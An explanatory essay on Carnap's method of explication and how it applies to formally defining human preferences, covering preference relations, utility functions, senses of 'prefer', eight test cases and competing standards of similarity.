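# Defining human preferences formally, and judging whether the definition is adequate

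## What it means to replace an informal concept with an exact one

A preference is a person's comparison of two things by how good each seems to her. For example, she might prefer a window seat to an aisle seat, or living in Lisbon to living in Leeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists three features that distinguish preferences from related concepts. A preference is an evaluation rather than a belief about the facts, it belongs to an individual or a group, and it compares two items, whereas words like "good" apply to one item at a time.

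The informal concept of a preference is enough for everyday speech, but economists, moral philosophers and AI researchers want to calculate with preferences, prove theorems about them or write them into software, so they need an exact definition. They have several, which conflict. One defines a person's preferences as a pattern in her choices, another as states of her mind, and a third as whatever she would want after thinking it over properly. To choose among them, we first need some idea of what makes an exact definition of an informal concept a good one.

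The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) offered such an idea in the 1940s, under the name *explication*. Österblom (2025) develops the method further in the doctoral thesis *Broadening Explication*, and describes it roughly as replacing a concept with a similar but more theoretically useful one. Carnap's standard example is fish. In the everyday sense he had in mind, a fish is any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called *piscis* and which covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. Carnap's explanation, quoted by Justus (2011) in *Carnap on concept determination*, is that animals fitting the narrower description have far more other properties in common than animals that merely live in water. Zoologists can therefore state many more general truths about piscis than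 about fish.

The concept piscis excludes whales, which speakers of the older language would have called fish without hesitating. Carnap thought overruling this clear case was worthwhile because the new concept supports a larger number of general statements. Justus points out that the biology is dated, since zoologists now exclude mammals mainly because of their ancestry. Nobody proposed using piscis at the fish market, so fishmongers can keep using the older concept.

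Carnap's name for the informal concept, here fish, is the *explicandum*, and his name for the exact concept that takes its place is the *explicatum*. In the case of preference, the explicandum is a person's preferring one thing to another, and the rival formal definitions each put forward an explicatum. Carnap judged an explicatum by four criteria:

- Similarity: people can use the explicatum in place of the explicandum in the contexts that matter for the purpose.
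- Exactness: the rules for using the explicatum are explicit and leave it no vaguer than the explicandum.
- Fruitfulness: the explicatum allows people to formulate many general statements, such as laws or theorems.
- Simplicity: the definition, and the laws in which the explicatum appears, have a simple form.

All four are matters of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* stresses. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret each of them, especially similarity.

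### Four steps, and a worked example

Carnap said more about what a good explicatum looks like than about how to arrive at one. In *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, Brun (2015) gives a four-step procedure: identify the task, set the conditions of adequacy, introduce the explicatum, and assess it. He applies it to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness.

Identifying the task means deciding which use of the word to make exact, which theory the new concept should fit into, and what the concept is for. "Hard", for example, can mean resistant to bending, breaking or scratching. Mohs's scale concerns scratching, and it defines the comparison "x is harder than y" rather than the adjective "hard". The concept is meant to fit into mineralogy, and its purpose is to order minerals in a way that is robust, easy to apply and useful for telling one mineral from another.

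The next step is to state the conditions of adequacy, which are the requirements the explicatum must meet. Some of Brun's conditions concern particular minerals. Diamond should come out harder than most other minerals, and talc should come out as not hard at all. Other conditions concern logical form. "Harder than" should be a relation between two things. If x is harder than y, then y should not be harder than x, and if y is also harder than z, then x should be harder than z. Others link the concept to related ones, so that x is harder than y exactly when y is softer than x. The last group concerns usefulness. The concept should cover all minerals, even if that makes it less precise, but it doesn't have to explain anything.

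Only then does the explicatum appear, and it is short: x is harder than y when x scratches y and leaves a visible mark.

Some minerals resist scratching differently on different faces or in different directions, so the test can give conflicting answers for the same pair of minerals. Brun judges that the scale's wide scope and ease of use outweigh this flaw. No formula yields such a verdict, which requires weighing the criteria against one another in light of the scale's purpose. Some conditions, however, cannot be traded off in this way. An explicatum that made diamonds soft would have failed, and so would an ambiguous or self-contradictory one.

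Following the steps in order offers some protection, because anyone who writes the definition first can easily pick conditions that it happens to meet. In practice, as Brun concedes, people go back and forth between the steps, and a failed attempt at step three often reveals an ambiguity that step one did not resolve.

The phrase "x scratches y" does not guarantee that if x scratches y and y scratches z, then x scratches z. Quartz scratches feldspar, feldspar scratches calcite, and quartz also scratches calcite, but somebody had to check that last fact about minerals. Whether people's preferences follow the same pattern is an open question, and part of the dispute over how to define them.

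### Why an explication is not a definition

A definition has two parts, the expression it defines and the expression that defines it. An explication has three: the old concept, the new concept, and a statement of the rules for using the new one. That statement may be a definition, such as "A piscis is a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate." But this definition doesn't establish whether the concept piscis can replace the concept fish in any of its uses.

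The standards of success also differ. A dictionary definition is true or false because it reports how people use a word. A stipulative definition announces how someone is going to use a word, as when somebody coined "veganism", so it can hardly be false, though it may or may not be useful. Brun argues that the definition in an explication is stipulative, and it is a good one if the resulting concept serves enough of the old concept's purposes and serves the new purposes better than the old concept did.

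The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes how astronomers adopted an exact definition of "planet" in 2006, after new discoveries had left them unsure which bodies to call planets. The International Astronomical Union resolved that a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Eight of the nine familiar planets meet all three conditions, but Pluto does not meet the third. The fact that people called Pluto a planet in 1990 does not refute the new definition, because the Union was not reporting how people used the word. A better objection would be that the third condition serves astronomy badly.

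An explication can be better or worse for a purpose, but it can't be true or false. Carnap's reason was that the explicandum, the old concept, is inexact. It has no exact boundary for the new concept to match, so several explicata can draw the line in different places and be equally legitimate. They can also coexist, each serving a different purpose. The choice among them is still constrained, because some serve a given purpose better than others, and people can argue about the purpose too.

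### Rankings and numbers

Most formal work on preference starts with a *preference relation*. It ranks, in pairs, the options one person has at one time, when she can have only one of them. The basic relation is *weak preference*, written A ≽ B, which means that she considers A at least as good as B. The other two notions are defined from it. She *strictly prefers* A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is *indifferent* between them (A ~ B) when both hold.

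Economists usually add two conditions. *Completeness* requires that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. *Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Completeness rules out having no view, which is different from being indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If she were indifferent, adding any small bonus to one side should make her prefer that side. But if the bonus were the rescue of one minor temple, she probably still couldn't answer. Some gaps like this close once the person learns more or reflects, others could close in more than one way, and some perhaps cannot close at all because she has no common basis for comparing the two losses. Many gaps are harmless. For example, someone who knows which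 of five objects she likes best can choose without ranking the other four.

Transitivity also has counterexamples, although it looks safer. Suppose a drinker is offered a thousand cups of coffee in a row, the first without sugar and each of the rest with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste a difference of one grain, so she is indifferent between every cup and its neighbour. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she plainly prefers the first.

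Defenders of transitivity reply that it is a standard for rational people, whatever actual people do, and their best-known argument is the money pump. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A. A dealer trades her C for A and ten cents, then B for C and ten cents, then A for B and ten cents. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument assumes that she will always be willing to pay something for the next swap, whatever has happened so far, so it doesn't apply to a collector who notices the pattern and stops trading.

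The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and compared "prefers" with "longer than". He argued that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length meant, and that the same is true of preference. On his view, transitivity is a condition of adequacy for a definition of preference, as it was for hardness. If he is wrong, a definition that requires transitivity will misdescribe people whose preferences violate it.

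A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome. It *represents* a preference relation if A ≽ B exactly when A's number is at least as large as B's. Suppose a commuter strictly prefers the train to the bicycle, and both to the bus. Each column of numbers below represents her ranking.

| Option | First function | Second function | Third function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 3 | 5 | 100 |
| Bicycle | 2 | 3 | 2 |
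| Bus | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a finite set of options, any complete and transitive ranking has such a function. One way to find it is to give each option the number of options that it is at least as good as, including itself, which produces the first column. Because the ranking is transitive, the train is at least as good as everything the bicycle is at least as good as. The train is also at least as good as itself, and the bicycle is not at least as good as the train, so the train's total must be higher. If the ranking were incomplete, no function could represent it, because the numbers would order every pair of options, including pairs the person does not rank. For an infinite set, even a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that this is true of someone who ranks bundles of two continuously divisible goods by the amount of the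 first and uses the second only to break ties.

If the numbers are *ordinal*, the three columns contain the same information, because only the order matters and any transformation that preserves it is harmless. The columns differ if the numbers are *cardinal*, because the sizes of the gaps then matter too. In the first two columns, the step from bus to bicycle equals the step from bicycle to train, but in the third, the second step is ninety-eight times the first. Cardinal numbers are usually compared to temperatures, since two rises in temperature that are equal in Celsius are also equal in Fahrenheit.

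The ranking alone does not determine which cardinal column is right. Economists get the extra information by asking about gambles, such as whether she would take the bicycle for certain or a coin toss between train and bus. The theorems that turn her answers into numbers require further assumptions about how she treats risk. Carnap saw the step from "warm" to "warmer" to "25 degrees" as the typical path of a maturing science. But according to Justus, he also warned that some psychological concepts may have no adequate numerical explicatum, and that it is then better to look for a good comparative one. Strength of preference might be such a concept.

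### Who has needed an exact concept, and for what

For most of the nineteenth century, economists assumed that people pursue pleasure, and when they mentioned preference at all, they took preferring X to mean getting more pleasure from it. Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 attacked this approach. Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so economists should use only rankings. Economists therefore came to treat preference as the basic notion for explaining and predicting what people choose, and they used utility functions to represent preferences rather than to measure a feeling.

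Measuring welfare requires more of the concept. An economist who compares the costs and benefits of a new dam converts people's gains and losses into money and adds them up. Ordinal numbers can't be added meaningfully, because they only rank each person's options. The commuter's 3 for the train and her neighbour's 3 for the car don't show which of them would lose more if the road closed.

Some moral philosophers need the concept of preference for a theory of what is good. Preferentialists hold that the satisfaction of individual preferences is the only thing valuable in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people think that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better, and most who defend the view refine it. An economist who wants to predict a smoker's purchases needs a definition that includes his preference for cigarettes, but a philosopher may need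 to exclude that preference because satisfying it may not be good for him.

Designers of AI systems have both problems at once. Many such systems learn to maximise a *reward function*, the machine-learning counterpart of a utility function, which assigns numbers to states or actions step by step. If the system is to act for a person, those numbers have to be based on her preferences, and often the only evidence of these is her behaviour, which includes mistakes. The designer wants the system to deliver what she prefers without reproducing those mistakes. A human assistant can usually guess what a vague instruction meant, but a program that maximises a reward function picks whatever scores highest, so an error in the definition of preference directly affects what the program does.

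## Fixing which concept of preference is to be defined

The first step in an explication is to specify which concept it will replace, and sometimes one sentence is enough. Pinder (2017), in *Does Experimental Philosophy Have a Role to Play in Carnapian Explication?*, repeats Carnap's example of replacing the everyday concept of salt with sodium chloride. A chemist might first say that she means the salt used in the kitchen, not salts in the wider chemical sense. Specifying the concept of preference takes longer, because people use "prefer" for several different things without noticing the change.

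### What people mean by "prefers"

When a waiter asks a customer whether she would prefer the soup or the salad, he only wants to know which to bring. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, calls this kind of preference a *choice ranking*. The customer prefers soup to salad if she chooses the soup when she knows she faces that choice. Engineers who build service robots want something similar. Abdel-Keream, Bessler and colleagues (2023), in *We'll give you what you want*, define a preference as a person's disposition to tend towards some options rather than others when she makes a decision. The customer can have this disposition before the waiter arrives, so this definition doesn't require an actual choice.

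People often choose what they like less. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, mentions people who go to the dentist although they loathe the thought of it. But people sometimes use "prefer" to mean only "enjoy more". When Hausman says that his mother prefers yellow roses to red ones, or that his dog prefers ground beef to dry dog food, he means that they enjoy one more than the other. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, also define preference in terms of liking, as any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something. They chose a definition wide enough to include habits and emotional reactions because they want to study how AI systems change people's preferences.

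Liking also differs from desire. A father who wants to suffer an illness in his daughter's place doesn't expect to enjoy it. A person can also have desires without ranking them. In another of Fanciullo's examples, someone wants a cold glass of water and also wants to catch a flight later. She may not prefer one to the other, because she has had no reason to compare them. If she then learns that fetching the water will make her miss the flight, she will come to prefer one, but she can still want the other.

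A *comparative evaluation*, in Hausman's terms, is a judgement that one thing is better than another in some respect. It can be partial or total. Hausman imagines Margaret Thatcher opposing state health care on ideological grounds while favouring more support for the National Health Service on political grounds. Each ranking is partial because it uses one criterion. To reach a total ranking, she has to settle the conflict and take into account everything she considers relevant.

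Hausman holds that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total comparative evaluations. In the chapter *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, Hausman (2012) argues that this is because economists expect a person's preferences, together with her beliefs and the constraints on her, to determine what she chooses. A ranking that left out something that affects her choices, such as a promise, could not do that. He also calls these evaluations subjective, and rejects defining preference by choice or by expected advantage to the person.

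People often leave considerations such as promises out of what they call a preference. Hausman, as Fanciullo quotes him, illustrates this with two descriptions of the same dinner. In the first, Jill drank water despite preferring wine, because she had promised her husband to stay sober. In the second, she drank water because she preferred to, and would have preferred wine if she had not made the promise. Both descriptions are natural English, but in the first her preference competes with the promise, while in the second the promise helps determine her preference. Hausman calls the first kind an *overall* preference, which covers most of what matters to her, and the second a *total* preference.

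Fanciullo accepts that there are two senses here but thinks the phrase "what matters to her" is too vague to explain them. He traces them to two kinds of desire. A person has a *genuine* desire for something when it attracts her. A *behavioural* desire is only a disposition to get the thing, like a reluctant patient's desire to visit the dentist. Jill's genuine desires and aversions favour the wine, while the desires that move her to act, taken together, favour the water.

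A preference is a particular person's comparative evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from "better" in an impersonal sense, although logicians use the same formulas for both. For example, a homeowner may think it would be better, considering everyone's interests equally, if the council built flats on the field behind his house, but still prefer that the council build them somewhere else.

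"Preference" also has a largely unrelated sense. People who say that affirmative action involves racial preferences mean that it gives members of some groups a better chance of a job or university place. Hausman points out that this doesn't imply that the employer likes those applicants more or thinks them superior.

The concept to be defined (the explicandum) is a person's evaluation of one possibility as better than another, as she understands the two. Most of the rival formal definitions are meant to replace this concept. Ordinary usage does not settle whether the evaluation takes her promises and duties into account, so a definition may include or exclude them, provided the choice is explicit.

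Even if the explicandum is an evaluation, the explicatum can consist of choices. Carnap replaced "warmer", which he took to depend solely on our sensations, with temperature, which scientists measure with thermometers. The replacement worked because the thing that feels warmer usually has the higher temperature. Similarly, an economist who replaces evaluations with choices needs people to usually choose the option they evaluate more highly.

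### Lambert's list

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a method for this kind of clarification to the mathematician and philosopher Johann Heinrich Lambert. In the preface to a 1771 book, Lambert listed five things to do before defining a philosophical term: separate its meanings, list its synonyms, map the concepts around it with examples and counterexamples, ask what people use it for, and look at the history of its use. He didn't fix their order because it depends on the case.

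Synonyms help separate the senses of "prefer" because they rarely match all of them. "She would rather have the salad" can replace "she prefers the salad" in almost any conversation, but "she enjoys the salad more" cannot if she is eating it on her doctor's advice. When a speaker accepts one paraphrase and rejects the other, we know which sense she has in mind. The word's history also helps, because a reader who knows that nineteenth-century economists used it for enjoyment will not mistake their claims for claims about evaluation.

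Carnap wanted the explicandum to be "at least practically clear", so that people who disagree about a definition are disagreeing about the same concept. Examples of what the word is and isn't meant to cover can achieve that before anybody has a definition. The philosopher P. F. Strawson questioned why we would replace the old concept if we can grasp it exactly, but Carnap asked for much less than an exact grasp.

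### What surveys can add

Philosophers have usually taken their examples from their own sense of the language, while experimental philosophers survey other people. Shepherd and Justus (2015), in *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, argue that such surveys are the best way to clarify an explicandum. They point out that Carnap himself proposed a similar method in 1955, which was to present speakers with possible situations and ask whether a word applied.

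Surveys can show where a concept is vague. For example, people are unsure whether to ascribe pain to a being that is part human and part robot. Surveys can also show that one word covers several concepts, identify a concept's central features, and reveal unexpected influences on people's judgements. In one study, extraverts and introverts differed over which actions were intentional. In another, the order of the moral cases affected the answers of professional philosophers as well as laypeople.

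Pinder describes a study of the word "innate" by Griffiths and colleagues that shows how the method works. The researchers varied whether an animal's trait was hard to change, whether it was typical of the species, and whether the animal was supposed to have it. For each of the eight combinations, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the trait was innate. The first two features were closely associated with their ratings, and the third less so.

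The studies that Shepherd and Justus list as examples concern intentional action, knowledge, free will, causation, pain and innateness, but not "prefer" or "want". A similar study of "prefer" would be easy to design, using stories that vary whether a person chooses a thing, enjoys it more and thinks it better. Without such data, any claim about how ordinary speakers use "prefer" is an educated guess.

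Pinder doubts that the data would help much in the way Shepherd and Justus suggest. He thinks a serious explicator already knows her field well enough to say which meaning she intends, and that the hard part is constructing a useful new concept. For example, the astronomers who redefined "planet" needed to know which properties the bodies orbiting the sun had in common, and they could not have learned that from a poll on what people call a planet.

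Pinder also proposes surveying the people an explicatum is meant for to find out what they consider central to the old concept. An explicatum does more good if these people adopt it, and they probably won't if it omits what they consider central. Pinder takes an example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who says that biologists measure an organism's fitness by counting its offspring and have mostly ignored philosophers' attempts to define fitness in other ways. On this proposal, someone defining preference for economists should survey economists, and someone defining it for the designers of AI systems should survey those designers.

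Pinder's objection is convincing for the main senses of "prefers", which Hausman could tell apart without a survey. It is weaker for cases where speakers hesitate, because a philosopher can easily assume that everyone shares her hesitation or confidence. Even if a survey gave a clear result, she could decide that the majority's usage doesn't suit her purpose, as zoologists did with the word "fish".

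### Eight test cases

A fixed set of cases makes it harder to defend a definition by choosing only the examples it fits. The eight cases below include some that distinguish the senses of "prefers" and two that contain no preference. Without those two, a definition could pass even if it implied a preference in every case. The second case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams and the third from the economist Amartya Sen. The verdicts are estimates of what competent speakers would say.

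| Case | Ordinary verdict | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A visitor picks tea over coffee and says she prefers it. | She prefers tea to coffee. | Very firm |
| 2. A man drinks petrol, believing it is gin. | He does not prefer drinking petrol to drinking nothing. | Very firm |
| 3. A guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes an apple when two remain. | She would like an apple both times, and prefers not to take the last one. | Firm that her preferences are consistent, less firm on how to describe them |
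| 4. A smoker wants to stop, and smokes. | He prefers stopping, although he also wants the cigarette. | Weak |
| 5. A paralysed patient prefers one treatment to another and cannot choose. | She has a preference. | Very firm |
| 6. A woman wants a distant friend to flourish and will never learn whether he does. | She prefers his flourishing to his not flourishing. | Very firm |
| 7. A man blinks when dust blows towards his eye. | The blink does not express a preference. | Very firm |
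| 8. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold. | It has no preference about the temperature. | Fairly firm |

Even the tea drinker's preference has to be described carefully. Abdel-Keream and colleagues point out that when someone asks "Would you like coffee or tea?", there may be no coffee or tea yet. The visitor is comparing drinking tea with drinking coffee, not one existing cup with another, or even owning one cup with owning another. Her answer also assumes that the two situations are otherwise alike. Someone who prefers coffee to tea need not prefer drinking coffee in agony to drinking tea while feeling splendid. We can therefore say firmly that this visitor prefers drinking tea this afternoon, but saying that she prefers tea in general is a further step.

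Hardly anybody will say that the man with the petrol preferred petrol, although he chose to drink what was in the glass and some people will say he wanted to drink "that". He preferred drinking gin and was wrong about what was in the glass. So a preference depends on how the person conceives of the options, and a true description of an option may not be one under which the person prefers it.

Sen's guest is in the same position as Jill at dinner. We can say that she would prefer to have the apple but is too polite to take the last one, or that she prefers to leave it once politeness is taken into account. Speakers will accept both descriptions, but not the claim that she has changed her mind about apples or contradicted herself, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. Economists disagree about how to represent that difference formally.

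The verdict on the smoker is the least secure of the eight. Many people would say that he prefers to stop and is failing. Others would say that he prefers to smoke at the moment he lights the cigarette, and a cynic would add that he has never really wanted to stop. Franklin and colleagues would describe him as having a *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences: he wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't. This describes the conflict without deciding which side of it is "his preference". The only firm part of the verdict is that his smoking doesn't prove he is insincere when he says he wants to stop. How a definition settles the rest shouldn't count much for or against it.

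Choice is missing in the case of the patient, and enjoyment in that of the distant friend. It makes sense to say that a patient who cannot move or speak prefers the treatment with fewer side effects. People also quite often have preferences about results they cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lottery outcomes, which nobody can choose between, though every ticket holder has a preference. The woman could perhaps have helped her friend at some time, but she will never have the pleasure of knowing that he is doing well. She cares about how his life goes. Whether his doing well makes *her* life better is a separate question, on which people are much less sure.

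A blink protects the eye, and a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, so both produce a result that somebody might prefer. The blink clearly doesn't express a preference, because it is a reflex. If someone had winked at a friend instead, we would have to ask what they meant by it. The thermostat is a little less clear, since people do say that it "wants" the room at twenty degrees. Most of them would probably say they were speaking loosely, though some philosophers argue that the word has real meaning here.

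### How the purpose changes which cases matter

A supermarket manager who forecasts cigarette sales can ignore the smoker's wish to stop, unless he is about to succeed. She can also ignore the paralysed patient and the distant friend, because neither case involves a purchase. But she can't ignore the petrol case, because if she infers from one sale that the customer likes petrol, she will wrongly expect him to buy it again.

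Online platforms are in much the same position as the supermarket. Franklin and colleagues report that companies that recommend songs or videos have largely stopped using people's ratings, because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better. Relying on behaviour is sensible if a company wants to predict clicks, but it can mislead a company that wants to give people what they would prefer to spend their evenings on, because some users, like the smoker, keep doing what they wish they could stop.

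For an economist measuring welfare, the petrol and the cigarettes are the central cases, because satisfying the apparent preference may leave the person worse off. In the case of the distant friend, the woman's preference is real, but the economist may have to leave it out of a measure of how well the woman's own life is going. Fanciullo concludes that welfare economists need both of his senses of preference, since behavioural preferences are closely connected with choice and genuine ones with welfare.

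The definition that Abdel-Keream and colleagues give is enough for a robot that serves breakfast, because it deals mainly with people who can say whether they want coffee or tea. In a hospital, the paralysed patient would be the most important of the eight cases. A robot that learned from video of its patients would also need a definition that handles the blink case, since otherwise it might count a reflex as a choice.

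The purpose of a definition affects how much a wrong verdict matters, but not which verdict is correct. The patient has a preference even if someone forecasting sales can safely ignore it. An economist may reasonably adopt a definition that fails in the patient's case, as long as the people who later use it in hospital software know about the failure.

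## Deciding how close the definition must stay to ordinary use

The eight verdicts show how people ordinarily use "prefers", but not how many of those verdicts a definition has to match. Carnap wrote in 1950 that people should be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they had used the old one, and added that "close similarity is not required". Brun points out that "most cases" can't be a simple count. A definition of preference that was right about every choice of drink and wrong about every choice of medical treatment would score well on such a count, but a hospital could not use it. Other philosophers have proposed more definite readings of similarity.

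### Agreement about cases

The strictest reading comes from the philosopher Joseph Hanna, who proposed in 1968 that an explicatum should settle only the borderline cases. The new concept must agree with the old one in every clear case, whether the old one clearly applies or clearly doesn't. (Hanna's formal version is looser, because it also allows the two concepts to apply to different kinds of thing.) Legislators often want something like this. If a law sets adulthood at eighteen, a man of forty is still an adult and a girl of six is still a child, and the law settles only the doubtful cases in between.

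Hanna's condition would have stopped zoologists from ceasing to classify whales as fish, and it would have ruled out replacing "warmer" with a concept measured by thermometer. Österblom quotes an example of Carnap's in which someone enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer shows the same temperature. The visitor says that she was mistaken in thinking the room was warmer, and nobody concludes that temperature is a bad replacement for "warmer".

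A more lenient condition would let the new concept leave out clear cases but not add any. Carnap once wrote that making the new concept too narrow is a less serious fault than making it too wide. But he also accepted new concepts wider than the old ones. For example, physicists assign a velocity of zero to a parked car, although in everyday speech only moving things have a velocity.

The weakest condition of this kind is that the old and new concepts must share at least some instances. Brun argues that even this is too strong, using the number two as an example. To build arithmetic out of sets, mathematicians take the empty set, ∅, as zero. Ernst Zermelo formed each further number by putting the previous one in a set by itself, while John von Neumann collected all the earlier numbers into a set.

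| Number | Zermelo's set | Von Neumann's set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {{∅}} | {∅, {∅}} |

The two sets in the last row are different, so the ordinary number two can be identical to at most one of them. But mathematicians can define addition and prove that 2 + 2 = 4 with either version, so both are adequate. Zero is a member of two only in von Neumann's version, but counting and adding don't depend on this difference.

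### Sameness of structure

In 1951, the philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed comparing whole systems of concepts rather than single ones. For example, we can replace each town on a map with a pair of coordinates, and "north of" with "has a larger second coordinate". No town is a pair of numbers, but whenever one town is north of another, its second coordinate is larger. Goodman's condition, *extensional isomorphism*, requires this kind of match between the old system and the new one. Both versions of the number two can meet it, because each belongs to a sequence with the same structure as the counting numbers. A utility function also matches a ranking in this way, with "greater than" replacing "strictly prefers".

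However, the commuter's ranking of train, bicycle and bus has the same structure as a ranking, from heaviest to lightest, of any three parcels of different weights. Something besides shared structure must therefore make the numbers represent her preferences rather than the parcels' weights.

It isn't always necessary either. Two rooms can feel equally warm although their temperatures differ slightly. "Feels as warm as" is therefore not transitive, like the drinker's indifference between neighbouring cups of coffee, but "has the same temperature as" is. Carnap knew that people miss small temperature differences and did not count this against the concept of temperature. Brun adds that Carnap's method replaces single concepts, for which Goodman's condition was never meant.

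### Quine's ordered pair

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine required a new concept to serve the same purposes people use the old one for. He took his main example from mathematics.

An ordered pair, written (x, y), is two things taken in a particular order. Logicians use ordered pairs to treat relations as sets. For example, they can represent a person's strict preferences as the set of all pairs (A, B) where she prefers A to B. The order matters because (tea, coffee) and (coffee, tea) represent opposite preferences. According to *Quine on Explication and Elimination* (2020), many philosophers found it unclear what an ordered pair was, and Quine cites Charles Sanders Peirce as someone who tried to explain what it *really* is.

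Quine thought that question unnecessary. He wrote down the one condition that pairs have to satisfy to do their job, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as follows:

If (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w.

An ordinary set of two things doesn't satisfy it, because sets have no order, and {tea, coffee} is the same set as {coffee, tea}. The mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski solved the problem with this definition:

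(x, y) = {{x}, {x, y}}

Kuratowski defined an ordered pair as a set containing two sets, one with only the first thing and one with both. The pair (tea, coffee) becomes {{tea}, {tea, coffee}}, while (coffee, tea) becomes {{coffee}, {tea, coffee}}, so the two pairs are different.

To check that the condition always holds, suppose that {{x}, {x, y}} and {{z}, {z, w}} are the same set. If x and y are different, this set has a one-element member, {x}, and a two-element member, {x, y}. The one-element members must match, so {z} = {x} and z = x. The two-element members must also match, so {z, w} = {x, y}, and since z = x, w = y. If x and y are the same, the set is {{x}}. Then {z} and {z, w} must both equal {x}, so x, y, z and w are all the same.

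Kuratowski's pairs also have properties that nobody had associated with ordered pairs. For example, the set {tea, coffee} is a member of the pair (tea, coffee). Under an earlier definition by Norbert Wiener, which also satisfies the condition, it is not a member. Quine called such properties "don't-cares". Both definitions do everything ordered pairs are needed for, so none of those uses can depend on this property. Quine held that an ordered pair has no further essence to capture once the condition holds. This was his answer to the objection that no set captures what makes a pair *ordered*.

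Quine's reading works well for ordered pairs because they serve one purpose, which logicians can state in a line. But people use the concept of preference to predict what someone will do, to explain what she did, to choose on her behalf, and to argue about what would be good for her. Someone who lists only prediction may be satisfied with a definition that is useless to a nurse who has to choose for a patient. Quine's approach still makes the disagreement easier to find, because the nurse can point to the purpose missing from the list.

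Performing the concept's function is only a minimum requirement for a definition. *Carnap's Geometrical Methodology* (De Benedetto, 2023) describes explication as carrying over the functions a concept has in a particular task, and gives Alfred Tarski's definition of truth as an example. Tarski wanted a concept that expresses the correspondence between a statement and a fact, so he set aside uses such as "a true friend". In De Benedetto's view, Aristotle's notion of truth also expresses this correspondence, but it doesn't meet Tarski's further requirement that the concept work inside a fully formal language.

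Quine's reading is the most useful of those so far, partly because it can accommodate the others. For example, if a statute must not change the status of anyone who is clearly an adult, its drafters can require its definition of "adult" to match ordinary use in clear cases.

### When a definition may overrule a clear case

Botanists' definitions of "berry" exclude strawberries and blackberries and include bananas and aubergines. Brun considers such a definition adequate in botany but inadequate in cookery, where it doesn't even roughly match what cooks call berries. The definition and the clear cases are the same in both settings and only the purpose differs, so we can't tell from a clear case alone whether the definition may contradict ordinary use about it.

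A reversal should also help with the task at hand. Justus reads Carnap as holding more generally that gains in precision and fruitfulness justify letting the new concept overrule the old one, which is too generous. The thermometer meets the stricter condition because it lets us explain why the room felt warmer to the visitor, who had just come in from the cold. A definition that overrules a verdict about preference should likewise help explain why someone reached that verdict. Suppose a man says he prefers opera to musicals but leaves every opera at the interval. A psychologist who concludes that he really prefers musicals can explain his claim by adding that he wants to seem cultured. By contrast, a definition that denies that the paralysed patient has a preference, merely because he can't choose, explains nothing about him.

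Scientists also sometimes keep two explicata that agree only in part. Justus describes two definitions of the stability of an ecological community, such as the plants in a meadow. The first, from the mathematical theory of changing systems, concerns an equilibrium, a state the community would stay in if nothing disturbed it. The equilibrium is stable if, for any distance ε from it, however small, there is a distance δ such that a community pushed less than δ away always stays within ε. The second, by the ecologist David Tilman, defines stability as the average total mass of the species over a period divided by the standard deviation of that total, which measures how much the total fluctuates. A higher value means a more stable community.

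Ecologists can calculate Tilman's number from field measurements, whereas checking the first definition directly would mean watching the meadow indefinitely. But Tilman's number doesn't refer to disturbances, so a meadow that has had ten calm years can score highly even if one drought would destroy it. Justus thinks a community's response to disturbance is indispensable to the concept of stability, so Tilman's definition may not be similar enough to that concept. Someone could still reasonably use it to compare how meadows did last year, but to decide which meadow will survive a drought, they would need to know how each one responds to disturbance.

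### How Carnap's view changed

In 1950, Carnap listed similarity to the original concept as one general criterion for explication, which he described as replacing a vague, prescientific concept (the explicandum) with an exact one (the explicatum). Many readers therefore assumed that the explicatum had to belong to a formal language. Carnap was more flexible in his replies to critics, published in a 1963 volume on his philosophy. He wrote that people should be able to use the explicatum for the same *purpose* as the explicandum, and that it may belong to a more exact part of ordinary language.

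In his reply to Goodman, Carnap also gave up looking for a single standard of similarity. Some situations might require the two concepts to have the same meaning, and others only that they apply to the same things. Carnap had required the second in his 1928 book. Goodman thought even that was too strict and proposed requiring the same structure instead. Carnap agreed that this might often be a good requirement.

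Carnap's replies are not entirely consistent. He also wrote in them that the only essential requirement was that the explicatum be more precise than the explicandum. As Österblom observes, an explicatum can't be more precise and also have the same meaning. Brun would require only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old. He argues that Carnap's fish example supports this, because the zoologists' concept would have been better for their purposes even if it had been as vague as the everyday one.

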